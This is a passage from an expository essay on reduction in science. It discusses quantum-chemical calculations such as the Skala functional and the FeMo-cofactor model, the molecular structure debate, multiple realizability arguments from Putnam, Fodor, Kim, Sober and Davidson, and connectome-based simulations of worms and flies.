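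*Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that chemists choose among hundreds of approximate functionals, often by relying on benchmarks or experimental results. B3LYP, one of the most widely used, combines several terms in proportions that its inventor originally fitted to measured energies.

| Approximation | Growth of cost with molecule size N | What it takes from experiment |
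|---|---|---|
| Born–Oppenheimer | (chemists combine it with a method below) | usually a rough structure to start from |
| Hartree–Fock | about N⁴ | nothing further |
| CCSD(T) | N⁷ | nothing further |
| Density functional theory | N³ to N⁵ or more | from almost nothing to dozens of fitted numbers |

Doubling the size of a molecule multiplies the computation needed for a CCSD(T) calculation by 128, but for the least demanding density functional calculations by only eight. Density functional theory is therefore the more practical method for large molecules, but it is also the one most likely to contain numbers from laboratory measurements, which count as added assumptions in a derivation.

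### How accurate a calculation has to be

The rate k of a chemical reaction depends on the height of its barrier, Eₐ, roughly as

k = A e^(−Eₐ/RT),

where A is a constant for the reaction, T is the temperature and R is the gas constant. At room temperature RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). If a calculated barrier is wrong by 1 kcal/mol, the predicted rate is wrong by a factor of e^(1/0.59), or a little over five. Chemists call an error below about 1 kcal/mol *chemical accuracy*.

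It is a demanding standard because chemists care about small differences between large energies. Even for two protons and one electron, an error of 1% in the total energy is nearly 4 kcal/mol, enough to change a calculated reaction rate by a factor of several hundred. On a standard set of reaction barriers, Luise and colleagues report an average error of 5.1 kcal/mol for the B3LYP functional, which changes a rate about 5,500-fold. The best of the established functionals they tested had an error of 1.2 kcal/mol, which changes a rate about eightfold.

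### Methylene, where calculation corrected experiment

Methylene, CH₂, is a short-lived molecule with only eight electrons. The spectroscopist Gerhard Herzberg identified it in 1959 and concluded from its ultraviolet spectrum that its three atoms lie in a straight line, or nearly so, in its lowest state. Theorists kept calculating that the molecule is bent. In 1970 Charles Bender and Henry Schaefer published an ab initio calculation that gave an angle of about 135°.

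*The rotational spectrum and hyperfine structure of the methylene radical* (Sears, Bunker and colleagues, 1982) describes how experimenters came to accept that methylene is bent. One group had trapped methylene in frozen noble gases and measured how its two unpaired electrons interact. The small value they obtained seemed to confirm that the molecule was nearly straight. Another group then showed that the value was small because the trapped molecules were rotating almost freely about one axis. Correcting for this rotation gave a bond angle of about 136°. Herzberg and a colleague re-examined the ultraviolet spectrum and found that it also fitted a bent molecule, if some of the expected lines were too blurred to see.

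Calculation also helped Sears and colleagues find new spectral lines. Earlier estimates had put methylene's bending vibration at 1,100 to 1,200 cm⁻¹ (the usual unit in spectroscopy). A calculation based on an ab initio energy curve gave 992, so they searched near there, and the measured value was 963. Theorists also came closer than the first direct measurement to the energy needed to lift methylene into its first excited state. They calculated 10 to 11 kcal/mol, the measurement gave over 19, and the accepted value is now 9.0.

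The methylene calculations are good evidence that chemists can derive chemical facts from quantum mechanics. Nobody could have fitted the calculations to the correct bond angle, because the experimenters had the wrong value. But methylene was about as large a molecule as anyone could treat this way in 1970.

### The state of the art

Two recent projects show how far chemists have pushed the size and accuracy of these calculations. In the first, Luise and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained a neural network called Skala to act as the exchange–correlation functional. They used about 400,000 energy differences, mostly from highly accurate calculations they ran on small molecules. The current version has an average error of 2.8 kcal/mol across 55 sets of benchmark problems, compared with 3.2 for the best established functional they tested, which belongs to a class that needs several times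 as much computation. For the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, Skala reaches chemical accuracy on 183 of 200 test cases, with an average error of 0.92 kcal/mol. The other 17, which no single electron configuration describes well, raise the average to 1.23.

Skala is partly derived from theory and partly learned from data. It learns one term of the energy and takes the others from theory, and its training data come mainly from approximate solutions of the Schrödinger equation rather than laboratory measurements. However, nothing guarantees its accuracy on molecules unlike those in the training set. When its developers trained it only on stable structures and reaction paths, it predicted the shapes of molecules no better than some of the simplest functionals. Its predictions improved after they added about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules. They had very little accurate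 data on transition metals such as iron, and they expect that molecules with strongly correlated electrons will need new methods.

Other chemists have begun to build Skala into their software. *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026) describes how to use it in CP2K, a popular simulation program. The paper still calls the exchange–correlation functional the "principal uncontrolled approximation" in practical simulations. An approximation is uncontrolled when there is no standard way to make its error steadily smaller. A month later, *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) extended the work from molecules to liquids and solids.

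The second project concerns nitrogenase, the enzyme bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The reaction happens at a cluster of seven iron atoms, one molybdenum, nine sulphur and one carbon. The cluster has so many unpaired electrons that some researchers thought ordinary computers could not simulate it, and a simplified model of it became a common test problem for future quantum computers. The model has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, which allows about 3 × 10³⁶ configurations.

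Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, calculated the model's lowest energy with conventional computers. They realised that the cluster has many competing states but that each is fairly simple, so the hard part is finding the right one to start from. They used fast Hartree–Fock calculations to narrow 78,750 candidates to 840, then applied increasingly demanding forms of coupled cluster theory to the most promising. They also used a second method with different sources of error. The two methods gave −22,140.4111 and −22,140.4101 hartrees, a difference of about 0.6 kcal/mol. On a cautious estimate, the uncertainty is 1.25 kcal/mol, or roughly one part in eleven million of the total energy.

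According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scerri argued that quantum chemists seldom estimate their errors without comparing their results with experiment. Zhai and colleagues partly answer this old complaint by estimating their errors from calculations alone, although they admit that they have no formal theory to justify their extrapolation.

They also say that the model's energy could not be measured. The model leaves out many orbitals and the movement of the surrounding protein. When they included more of these, they had to use a cruder method, which can rank the states only to within about 5 kcal/mol. They have not yet calculated how the enzyme makes ammonia, but they found several states with almost the same energy, including one that most earlier density functional studies had missed.

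The calculation also depended on an experiment at the very start. The positions of the atoms in the cluster came from X-ray crystallography.

### One equation for different molecules

Chemists nearly always start from a known structure, and some philosophers think they must. Ethanol and dimethyl ether are *isomers*, meaning that they consist of the same atoms (two carbons, six hydrogens and one oxygen) joined differently. Ethanol boils at 78 °C and dimethyl ether at −24 °C, but the full Hamiltonian is the same for both because it depends only on the numbers, masses and charges of the particles.

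In the 1970s the chemist Guy Woolley began to argue that molecular structure is a serious problem for the reduction of chemistry. The full Hamiltonian stays the same if someone swaps two identical nuclei, or rotates or reflects the whole molecule, and its lowest-energy state has the same symmetries. In that state no particular hydrogen is attached to the oxygen, and the molecule points in no particular direction. A definite structure appears only after a chemist fixes the nuclei in place in the calculation.

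Critics have drawn different conclusions from this. Hans Primas held that quantum mechanics is incomplete or false. Robin Hendry argues that molecular structure is strongly emergent. Seifert explains in *Philosophy of Chemistry* that, on Hendry's view, a molecule would behave differently if only the basic laws governing its parts were at work, so the structure of the whole must influence the parts. Hendry still accepts that a molecule's chemical properties cannot change without some physical change.

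A related objection is that holding nuclei still violates Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a particle cannot have an exact position and an exact momentum at once. Scerri replies that chemists solve the equation for many different positions of the nuclei, which in effect restores the nuclei's motion. He adds that a thriving branch of quantum chemistry does without the Born–Oppenheimer approximation.

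The isomers are a harder problem, but part of it has a simple answer. With enough computing power, a chemist could calculate the energy of every possible arrangement of ethanol's nine nuclei without assuming any structure. Ethanol and dimethyl ether would both appear in the results, each with lower energy than any slightly different arrangement. Which of the two structures a particular molecule has depends on how it formed, much as Newton's laws allow many solar systems and ours depends on its history. Hendry's followers can still object that this calculation treats the nuclei as already having definite positions. Quantum mechanics also allows a molecule to be in a *superposition*, a combination of both structures at once, and nothing in the full equation explains why it should have only one.

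### Is this just the measurement problem?

Friedrich Hund noticed the same difficulty in 1927, in molecules that, like Anderson's sugar, come in left-handed and right-handed forms. If |L⟩ and |R⟩ are the two forms, the state of lowest energy is neither of them but the superposition

|+⟩ = (|L⟩ + |R⟩)/√2.

Chemists, however, always find a molecule that is either left-handed or right-handed. Hund answered that the switch between the two forms can be extremely slow. This explains why a left-handed molecule stays left-handed, but not why it had a definite handedness to begin with.

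Franklin and Seifert (2021), in *The Problem of Molecular Structure Just Is The Measurement Problem*, argue that chemistry has no special difficulty here. The measurement problem is a puzzle about quantum mechanics in general, and they use the philosopher Tim Maudlin's version of it. Three statements all look true but cannot be true together:

- The wavefunction describes a system completely.
- The wavefunction always changes according to the Schrödinger equation.
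- Measurements have definite outcomes.

If a system starts in a superposition, the first two statements imply that the measuring device ends up in one too, which contradicts the third. Franklin and Seifert show that handed molecules, isomers and Anderson's example of ammonia all fit this pattern. Any solution that explains why a pointer on a dial ends up in one place should therefore also explain why a molecule has one structure.

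Franklin and Seifert test this on some of the best-known solutions to the measurement problem. In the many-worlds interpretation, an isolated molecule generally has no definite structure. When it interacts with its surroundings, the different structures stop interfering with each other within femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), and each continues in what is effectively a separate world. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, particles always have positions and the wavefunction guides them, but the nuclei of an isolated molecule may not be arranged as chemists describe until the molecule interacts with its surroundings. A third group of theories changes the Schrödinger equation so that superpositions sometimes collapse by themselves. Franklin and Seifert conclude that the missing structure is no evidence for strong emergence on any of the three.

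This seems a good reply to Hendry. The argument about molecules has the same form as one about the positions of pointers, and philosophers do not usually conclude that those positions are strongly emergent. But the reply also means that a complete derivation of molecular structure requires a solution to the measurement problem, on which physicists have disagreed for a century. In the meantime, chemists assume that nuclei have definite positions, and they can say exactly where in the derivation they make this assumption.

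*Is the problem of molecular structure just the quantum measurement problem?* (Fortin and Lombardi, 2021) argues that solving the measurement problem would help to account for molecular structure as chemists understand it, but would not be enough. *Relational Quantum Mechanics, Causal Composition, and Molecular Structure* (Esser) adds that interactions shape molecules as they form, and scientists generally lack detailed models of how this happens, so choosing an interpretation of quantum mechanics does not complete the explanation. This gap is real, but it is a failure of derivation in practice and gives little reason to think that physics leaves the structure undetermined.

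### The periodic table and Scerri's change of mind

Scerri was once a leading critic of reduction. His main example was the periodic table, which most textbooks present as a triumph of quantum mechanics. In *The Changing Views of a Philosopher of Chemistry*, he explains why he gave up his earlier position.

The number of electrons that fit in an atom's nth shell, 2n², is easy to derive from quantum mechanics. The first four shells hold 2, 8, 18 and 32. But the rows of the periodic table have lengths of 2, 8, 8, 18, 18, 32 and 32, with every length after the first occurring twice. Chemists get the right sequence from the Madelung rule, which gives the order in which electrons fill the orbitals. Nobody had convincingly derived the rule from quantum mechanics, and about 20 elements, including chromium, seemed to break it. Scerri took this as evidence that the periodic table had not been reduced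 to quantum mechanics.

Around 2012 Scerri read the work of the theoretical chemist Eugen Schwarz, which persuaded him that the rule does not give the real order of filling for most elements. In scandium, for example, the 3d orbital fills before 4s, although the rule puts 4s first. The exceptions also look less mysterious when chemists average over all the states of each configuration, which better reflects atoms in solids, liquids and compounds. With this averaging, the energies of two competing configurations cross at around iron, and Hartree–Fock calculations reproduce the crossing almost exactly where measurements put it. "Mea culpa. I was wrong," Scerri writes. He now regards chemistry as more or less a reduced science, and reduction as a process that scientists can continue without ever finishing.

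He also admits that he had "political reasons" for his earlier view. In the 1990s he and others were trying to establish the philosophy of chemistry as a field, and it would have had less to study if chemistry were only applied physics. His change of mind does not settle everything, because the doubled rows of the periodic table are real even if the Madelung rule is not fundamental, and calculating atoms one by one can reproduce the pattern without giving a general reason for it.

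### Lombardi's case against reduction

In *Chemistry is not explained by quantum mechanics*, Olimpia Lombardi (2026) still argues that the two sciences have different subjects. She says physicists study how objects move, while chemists study substances, such as iron and oxygen, and how they turn into other substances. Chemists explain those changes by the structure of molecules, which they define by the relative positions of the nuclei. Quantum particles do not generally have definite positions, so quantum chemists have to combine quantum mechanics with classical assumptions, and she thinks the two are not fully compatible. In earlier work with Martín Labarca, which Seifert describes, Lombardi held that chemistry and physics describe different but equally objective sets of things, connected by laws that do not reduce one to the other.

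Lombardi is right that quantum chemistry is a mixture, and this counts against the claim that chemists have deduced their science from the Schrödinger equation alone. It is weaker support for the view that chemical facts are independent of physical ones. Calculations from quantum mechanics gave the correct bond angle in methylene while chemists still believed in a different one, which would be a strange coincidence if the two sciences described separate realms.

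Vague concepts may be a less metaphysical obstacle to deriving some of chemistry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Schwarz's view that quantum mechanics can in principle yield every well-defined numerical property of the elements, but that many basic chemical concepts are too "fuzzy" to derive. Chemists disagree, for example, about which molecules count as aromatic. A bridge law for "aromatic" would first need a definition they all accept.

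Chemists also have to know what to calculate. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London gave the first quantum description of a chemical bond. Scerri recounts that the physicist Eugene Wigner used to tease Heitler by asking which compounds nitrogen and hydrogen would form, and Heitler, who knew no chemistry, couldn't tell him. A computer could now search the arrangements of a few nitrogen and hydrogen atoms and find ammonia among the stable ones. Larger molecules have far too many arrangements to search, so chemists use what they have learned in the laboratory to decide which ones to calculate.

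## Can psychology be derived from physics?

The Schrödinger equation applies to the electrons and nuclei in a brain just as it does to those in a benzene molecule. But a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and no computer could solve the equation for even one of them. Many philosophers see a bigger obstacle than the size of the calculation. Even with the solution, deriving psychology would require bridge laws specifying which arrangements of particles count as being in pain, or as believing that it will rain, and these philosophers doubt that such laws exist.

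### Putnam's octopus

The best-known reason for doubt comes from Putnam, who proposed the layered picture of science with Oppenheim in 1958. In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), he argued against the theory that each psychological state is a physical-chemical state of the brain.

1. If pain is a certain brain state, then every creature in pain must be in that state, and no creature that cannot feel pain could ever be in it.
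2. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all feel pain, and their brains differ greatly. Creatures on other planets may feel pain too.
3. It is very unlikely that all these creatures share one physical-chemical state that painless creatures could never have.
4. The theory also makes the same claim about every other psychological state. If hunger, say, is one physical state in a mammal and another in an octopus, the theory is false.

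This is an argument from likelihood, and Putnam admitted it could be wrong. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up with very similar structures. Evolution might likewise arrive at the same physical basis for pain everywhere, but Putnam thought this was an ambitious assumption.

He proposed instead that pain is a *functional state*, a state defined by what it does. He imagined a table that gives, for each combination of an organism's state and sensory inputs, the probability of each possible next state and each possible movement. An organism in pain has a certain kind of table and is receiving certain kinds of inputs, typically ones that signal damage to its body and that it strongly prefers to avoid. The table contains nothing about neurons, so a silicon machine could in principle have the same one. Philosophers call this view functionalism,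 and it made multiple realizability look like a normal feature of minds.

### Fodor's money

Fodor extended the argument to all the special sciences, and his main example came from economics. Gresham's law holds, roughly, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people spend the poorer coin and keep the richer one. To derive this law in Nagel's way, an economist would need a bridge law that says in physical terms what a payment is. It would have to look something like this:

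x is a payment if and only if x is P₁ or P₂ or P₃ or …

Here P₁ might describe someone handing over a string of wampum (the shell beads that some Native Americans and colonists used as money), P₂ someone handing over a dollar bill, and P₃ someone signing a cheque. A modern list would also need an entry for changes of electric charge in a bank's computers. Each entry would be enormous. The one for the dollar bill, for example, would have to cover the countless ways a bill can change hands and describe, in physical terms, the people and institutions that make it money.

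Fodor granted that every payment is a physical event that obeys the laws of physics, and that an immortal physicist could list all actual payments once history was over. But that list would not be a law, because a law also has to cover what would happen in other circumstances. The bridge law would therefore need an entry for every kind of money that people could have used but never did, and the entries would have nothing physical in common that matters to economics. Fodor wrote that it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if payments matched a category that physicists use in their own laws.

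He thought psychology was in the same position, because different nervous systems, or one nervous system at different times, may perform the same psychological function in different ways. He also used the argument to explain why laws in the special sciences have exceptions. Suppose a psychological law links a firm intention to an action. Most of the physical states that amount to having the intention lead to the action, but a few do not, perhaps because of a lapse in the nervous system that only a physiologist can explain. Psychologists could remove the exceptions by writing a separate law for each physical state, but then they would have no general laws about intentions.

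### The peg and the telephone

Putnam later used a simple example to argue that a derivation may fail to explain anything. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A rigid cube with sides of 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one, because the diagonal of its face is (15/16) × √2, or about 1.33 inches. In principle someone could deduce this from the positions and interactions of every particle in the cube and the board, but Putnam thought this would bury the relevant facts under irrelevant ones. The geometrical explanation applies equally to wood, steel and ice.

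The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes a similar case about people from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a telephone, and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows that the emergency number is 911 can predict that the next digit will be another 1, based on what the pedestrian saw, knows and intends. A nervous system can learn the number, recognise an emergency and move a finger in endlessly many ways, so a physiologist who studied one pedestrian's neurons and muscles would miss the regularity that holds for all such pedestrians.

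The geometrical explanation of the peg is better for most purposes, but it is less clear whether this counts against reduction. Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism*, pointed out that reduction requires a derivation, and Putnam had conceded that the derivation exists. Putnam had also argued that the laws of capitalism can't be deduced from facts about brains without extra assumptions that are accidental from the standpoint of physics, such as who owns what. Lugg replied that the same is true inside physics. Kepler's laws follow approximately from Newton's only if one also assumes that the sun is much heavier than the planets and that the planets are far apart, yet nobody concludes that Kepler's laws are irreducible.

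This reply works as long as the extra assumptions are short enough to state. The assumptions about the planets fit in one sentence, but those about capitalism would include a physical description of ownership, which would again require Fodor's list.

### Reducing one species at a time

In an early reply to Putnam, the philosopher David Lewis argued that pain could be one physical state in humans and another in octopuses. He compared this to a lottery with one winning number per week. The claims that there is only one winning number, that it is 03, and that it is 61 seem contradictory, but they are consistent if 03 won this week and 61 won last week.

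Temperature is the textbook example of successful reduction, even though it has many physical realizations. The bridge law that links it to the average kinetic energy of molecules holds for gases. In a solid, the molecules can only vibrate about fixed positions, and in a plasma, the atoms have split into ions and electrons. Even empty space can have a temperature because of the radiation in it.

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, turned this reply into a general programme of *local reductions*. For a mental state M and a species or type of physical structure S, he proposed bridge laws of the form

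if x has structure S, then x is in M if and only if x is in physical state P.

With enough of these laws, scientists could derive human psychology from human neurobiology, and octopus psychology from octopus neurobiology.

Kim went on to argue that multiple realizability, which philosophers had used to defend psychology as an independent science, threatens it. He compared pain with jade, a name shared by two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If geologists examined millions of green samples of jade and then discovered that all of them were jadeite, they would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite. "Jade is green" is therefore two laws joined together, not a single law that observations of jade can support.

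If pain has quite different physical bases in different creatures, it should be like jade, which is two different minerals under one name. Suppose psychologists have established that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. On Kim's view, this holds because of how human brains are wired, so it gives no reason to expect the same of a Martian with different wiring. There would be theories of human pain and of reptile pain, but no science of pain in general.

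Defenders of psychology have resisted this conclusion (McClamrock flatly rejects it in *Emergence Unscathed*), and the comparison with jade seems to assume too much. Researchers can test whether a regularity carries over from one kind of creature to another, and they could find that it holds across very different nervous systems, though that would be surprising. Ned Block objected that local reductions leave out what the pains of dogs and people have in common. Kim answered that functionalists can only point to a shared pattern of causes and effects, which a believer in local reduction can also accept.

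A more practical difficulty is that the structures have to be very narrowly defined. Brains change as people grow, learn and recover from injury, and two people with the same belief may have little in common at the level of neurons. Kim accepted that a bridge law might hold for very few individuals, or for one person only at certain times. He said that this wouldn't change the metaphysics, because each person's neurobiology would still determine their psychology. He was right, but the reduction would be less useful, because a scientist who had worked out the bridge laws for one person would have to start again for the next.

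Brains may be less varied than this suggests. Neuroscientists have learned a great deal about human vision by studying macaque monkeys, which suggests that the two species process images in similar ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Bickle points to research showing that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of molecules inside their neurons to turn short-term memories into long-term ones. Experimenters have altered a single protein in this chain to breed animals that can form short-term memories but can't make them last.

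William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that philosophers create much of the apparent variety in the brain states behind a mental state by describing minds coarsely and brains finely. If any state that makes an animal look for food counts as hunger, many creatures share it, but an equally coarse description of their brains might show that they share a brain state too. This criticism is strongest for basic functions such as vision and memory. It is weaker for a belief about which number to call in an emergency, which no macaque has and each person learned in a different way. Human affairs depend heavily on states like this.

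### Sober's defence of explanation from below

Lewis and Kim tried to make the list of realizations shorter. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, asked why a long list should be a problem at all. Suppose the higher-level law is "if P then Q", that A₁, A₂ and so on are all the ways of having P, and that B₁, B₂ and so on are all the ways of having Q. Then this argument is valid:

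1. If A₁ then B₁, if A₂ then B₂, and so on.
2. Something has P if and only if it has A₁ or A₂ or …
3. Something has Q if and only if it has B₁ or B₂ or …
4. Therefore, if P then Q.

Fodor objected to derivations of this sort because he thought laws cannot contain arbitrary lists. It is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat. But he didn't think it was a law that either sunlight on plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat. Sober replied that the derivation seems to explain the higher-level law well even though it is "peppered with the word 'or'". It is also not obvious which laws contain lists. The law that water boils above 100 °C covers 101 °C, 102 °C and every other higher temperature, yet people still accept it as a law.

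As for the peg, Sober said that an account of its particles may tell people more than they want to know, but it is still an explanation. Scientists want depth as well as generality, and he saw no objective rule for choosing between them. His example was smoking. Suppose that cigarettes cause cancer through either of two ingredients, A₁ and A₂, and that any given cigarette contains one or the other. The probability that a smoker gets cancer is then a weighted average:

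Pr(cancer | smoking) = Pr(cancer | A₁) × Pr(A₁ | smoking) + Pr(cancer | A₂) × Pr(A₂ | smoking).

To take invented numbers, if A₁ gives a risk of 20%, A₂ gives a risk of 10%, and half of smokers inhale each, then the overall risk is 15%. A doctor who knows which ingredient a patient inhaled can predict that patient's risk better than one who knows only that the patient smoked. If manufacturers change their tobacco so that nine in ten smokers inhale A₁ and the rest inhale A₂, the overall risk rises to 19%, even though the risk from each ingredient stays the same. Statistical regularities in psychology could shift in the same way when the mix of people or circumstances behind them changes.

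Sober ended with an argument that multiple realizability actually supports a kind of reductionism. Those who use the idea nearly always assume that the physical facts at a given time determine the psychological facts at that time. If M stands for all of a system's higher-level properties now, P for all its physical properties now, and B for some later event, it follows that

Pr(B | P and M) = Pr(B | P).

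Someone who knew every physical fact would not make better predictions by also learning the psychological facts. But physical details can improve a prediction based on psychology, as they do for the smoker.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but nobody can write out the list in the second premise for any belief or desire, and nobody knows P for any living person. Sober says that he is not defending reduction in practice.

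### Are mental causes redundant?

Kim developed another argument over many years and set it out at length in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). It challenges people who accept that the physical facts determine the mental ones but deny that the mental reduces to the physical. Suppose someone wants a drink and reaches for a glass.

1. The desire caused the arm to move.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, so some event in the brain was enough to make the arm move.
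3. The desire is not identical to anything physical.
4. Ordinary actions don't have two separate and sufficient causes, in the way that a man has if two assassins shoot him at the same moment.

These four statements can't all be true. Kim thought that anyone who keeps the third must give up the first, which leaves the desire with no causal role. He concluded that mental states must either reduce to physical ones or have no effects. He had already argued in the 1992 paper that each instance of a mental state has exactly the causal powers of its physical basis, since otherwise new powers would "magically emerge" at the higher level.

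One common answer is that the argument seems to apply equally to genes, earthquakes and interest rates, and few people believe that earthquakes have no effects. Stephen Yablo gave a different answer in *Mental Causation* (1992). A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it would have pecked at crimson too, so it is more accurate to say that it pecked because the triangle was red. Being scarlet is one way of being red, so the two are not rival causes. Likewise, if a certain brain state is one way of wanting a drink, the desire and the brain state needn't be rival causes.

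Yablo's answer seems right about explanation and fits the peg example, but it leaves open why so many different physical states should produce the same regular behaviour. Loewer (2009), *Why is there anything except physics?*, takes its title from a question that Fodor asked while defending himself against Kim, and Fodor admitted that he didn't know the answer. The dispute is about what does the causing, so settling it either way would bring psychologists no closer to a bridge law for thirst.

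### Davidson's argument from rationality

Donald Davidson reached a similar conclusion to Fodor's by a route that doesn't depend on how varied brains are. In *Mental Events* (1970) he defended three principles that look inconsistent:

- Some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental ones.
- Wherever one event causes another, the two fall under a strict law, one without exceptions or clauses such as "other things being equal".
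- There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

Davidson reconciled them by holding that each mental event is also a physical event. A decision that causes an arm to move falls under a strict law when described in physical terms, but not when described as a decision. He also accepted that physical facts determine mental ones, and he brought the word "supervenience" into discussions of the mind to describe this relation.

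Davidson based his case for the third principle on how people work out what others think. If a woman picks up an umbrella, people might infer that she expects rain, but only if they also assume that she wants to stay dry, thinks umbrellas keep rain off, and isn't returning the umbrella to a friend. Each of these assumptions depends on many others, and people adjust the whole set so that she seems broadly reasonable. Physicists don't use this standard when they measure a charge or a mass. Davidson argued that a strict law linking beliefs to brain states would connect two kinds of description that are judged by different standards, and that new evidence could always require revising one without the other.

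This argument applies much better to beliefs, desires and intentions than to pain or short-term memory, which hardly involve rationality. It also sets a very high standard, since geology and biology have few strict laws either, and derivations in chemistry rely on many approximations. Davidson allowed that rough generalisations linking minds and brains could be true and useful. His argument therefore doesn't exclude approximate derivations like those in chemistry, though if he is right, researchers could never refine such generalisations into exact laws about beliefs.

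### A microprocessor as a test animal

All these philosophers were arguing about what a finished science of the brain could do. A more immediate question is whether neuroscientists' methods could find the right higher-level description even if they had complete data. This is hard to test on a brain because nobody knows the correct answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that people understand completely. The chip powered the Apple I, and a close variant powered the Atari 2600 games console.

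In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502 chip as it started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour. They had the full wiring diagram and could record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with the neurons of a brain. They then applied standard neuroscience techniques to the chip.

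- They disabled one transistor at a time, as neurologists study patients with damage to one part of the brain. Disabling certain transistors stopped only one of the games. A careless researcher might have announced the discovery of a Donkey Kong transistor, but the transistors carry out simple steps that have nothing specifically to do with any game.
- They checked whether each transistor's activity tracked the brightness of the latest spot on the screen, as physiologists look for neurons that respond to a particular sight. Some transistors appeared to be strongly "tuned" to brightness, although they had no direct role in producing it.
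- They averaged the activity over regions of the chip and found rhythms that looked like those in recordings from brains.
- They used statistical methods to reduce the activity of all the transistors to a few main patterns. Some of the patterns matched real features, such as the chip's clock, but most were hard to interpret.

An engineer would explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses its registers and arithmetic unit to carry it out. None of the analyses produced this explanation. Jonas and Kording concluded that many approaches in neuroscience, "when used naïvely", do not produce meaningful understanding, and that the shortage of data may not be the main problem.

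The qualification about naïve use matters because neuroscientists usually combine methods and start with ideas about what a brain region does. An experimenter who already suspected that the chip contained an adder could have tested for one. A chip also differs from a brain in many ways. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that a microprocessor has a hierarchy of modules, and that nobody knows whether the brain can be summarised that way. If it can't, the brain could be even harder to understand.

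The study still illustrates the gap between predicting a system and understanding it. The simulation reproduced everything the chip did, so in one sense its makers could derive the chip's behaviour from its parts. But they couldn't get the higher-level description from the data. Someone who only wants a prediction could perhaps skip psychology and simulate the brain.

### Simulating a worm and a fly

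The obvious test case is an animal with very few neurons. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302, and biologists published a nearly complete diagram of their connections, a *connectome*, in 1986. Forty years later, nobody can predict what a worm will do from that diagram alone.

Francesco Randi and colleagues found one reason in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They used light to activate individual neurons in living worms while recording from many others, and measured how signals travel between more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The results differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because of neuropeptides, molecules that a neuron releases and that drift to neurons it has no direct connection to. A wiring diagram leaves these signals out. Researchers have built simulated worms that wriggle realistically towards food, but they had to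 fit the strengths of the connections to recordings of real neural activity, so these simulations, like the Skala functional in chemistry, are partly learned from data.

The fruit fly has given better results. Its brain has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and an international consortium published its complete wiring diagram in 2024. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the diagram into a simulation with very few added assumptions. Every simulated neuron works the same way, adding up its inputs, gradually losing charge, and firing when it reaches a threshold. The strength of each link depends on the number of contacts between the two neurons, and a single adjustable number sets the overall scale. When the researchers activated the neurons that taste sugar, the simulation predicted activity in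 the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. It also predicted which other neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae, and most of the predictions they tested in real flies were correct.

Work since then has extended this approach to movement. The 2024 diagram covered only the brain, but a fly's leg muscles are controlled by a nerve cord in its body, and in 2025 two teams released diagrams that include both. The same year, Sarah Pugliese and colleagues simulated the nerve cord in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*. Stimulating a neuron that triggers walking produced a rhythm in the neurons that drive the legs, and the team traced this rhythm to a circuit of three neurons. In 2026 the company Eon Systems connected Shiu's brain model to a simulated body, which walked, groomed and fed. The brain model chose between these actions,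 but separate controllers produced the leg movements, so the demonstration did not derive a fly's behaviour from its wiring alone.

These are real successes for derivation from below, and sceptics would hardly have predicted that such a crude model neuron would work so well. But the successes mostly concern short, reflex-like responses to a definite stimulus. No simulation can predict what a particular fly will do over the next few minutes, which also depends on whether it is hungry, what it has learned, and what it has just been doing. The diagrams lack most of what determines these things, including how strong each connection is at a given moment, which ion channels each neuron has, and where neuropeptides act. The electron microscope images behind the fly diagrams also do not show most of the direct electrical links between neurons. Each diagram describes only one animal, which had to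 die before anyone could map it.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how much the missing details matter in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They built artificial networks that shared the same wiring but differed in the properties of individual neurons. They trained one network to reproduce part of another's activity and checked whether the rest matched. Often it didn't, so the wiring alone left the activity largely undetermined. Recording from a small subset of the neurons was frequently enough to predict the rest. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to predict a nervous system, but they would need to observe its activity as well as know its wiring.

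Mammals are much further off. In 2025, a consortium published the largest map so far to combine the detailed structure of mammalian brain tissue with recordings of its activity. It covers about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which is less than a millionth of the volume of a human brain.

### Psychology at its own level

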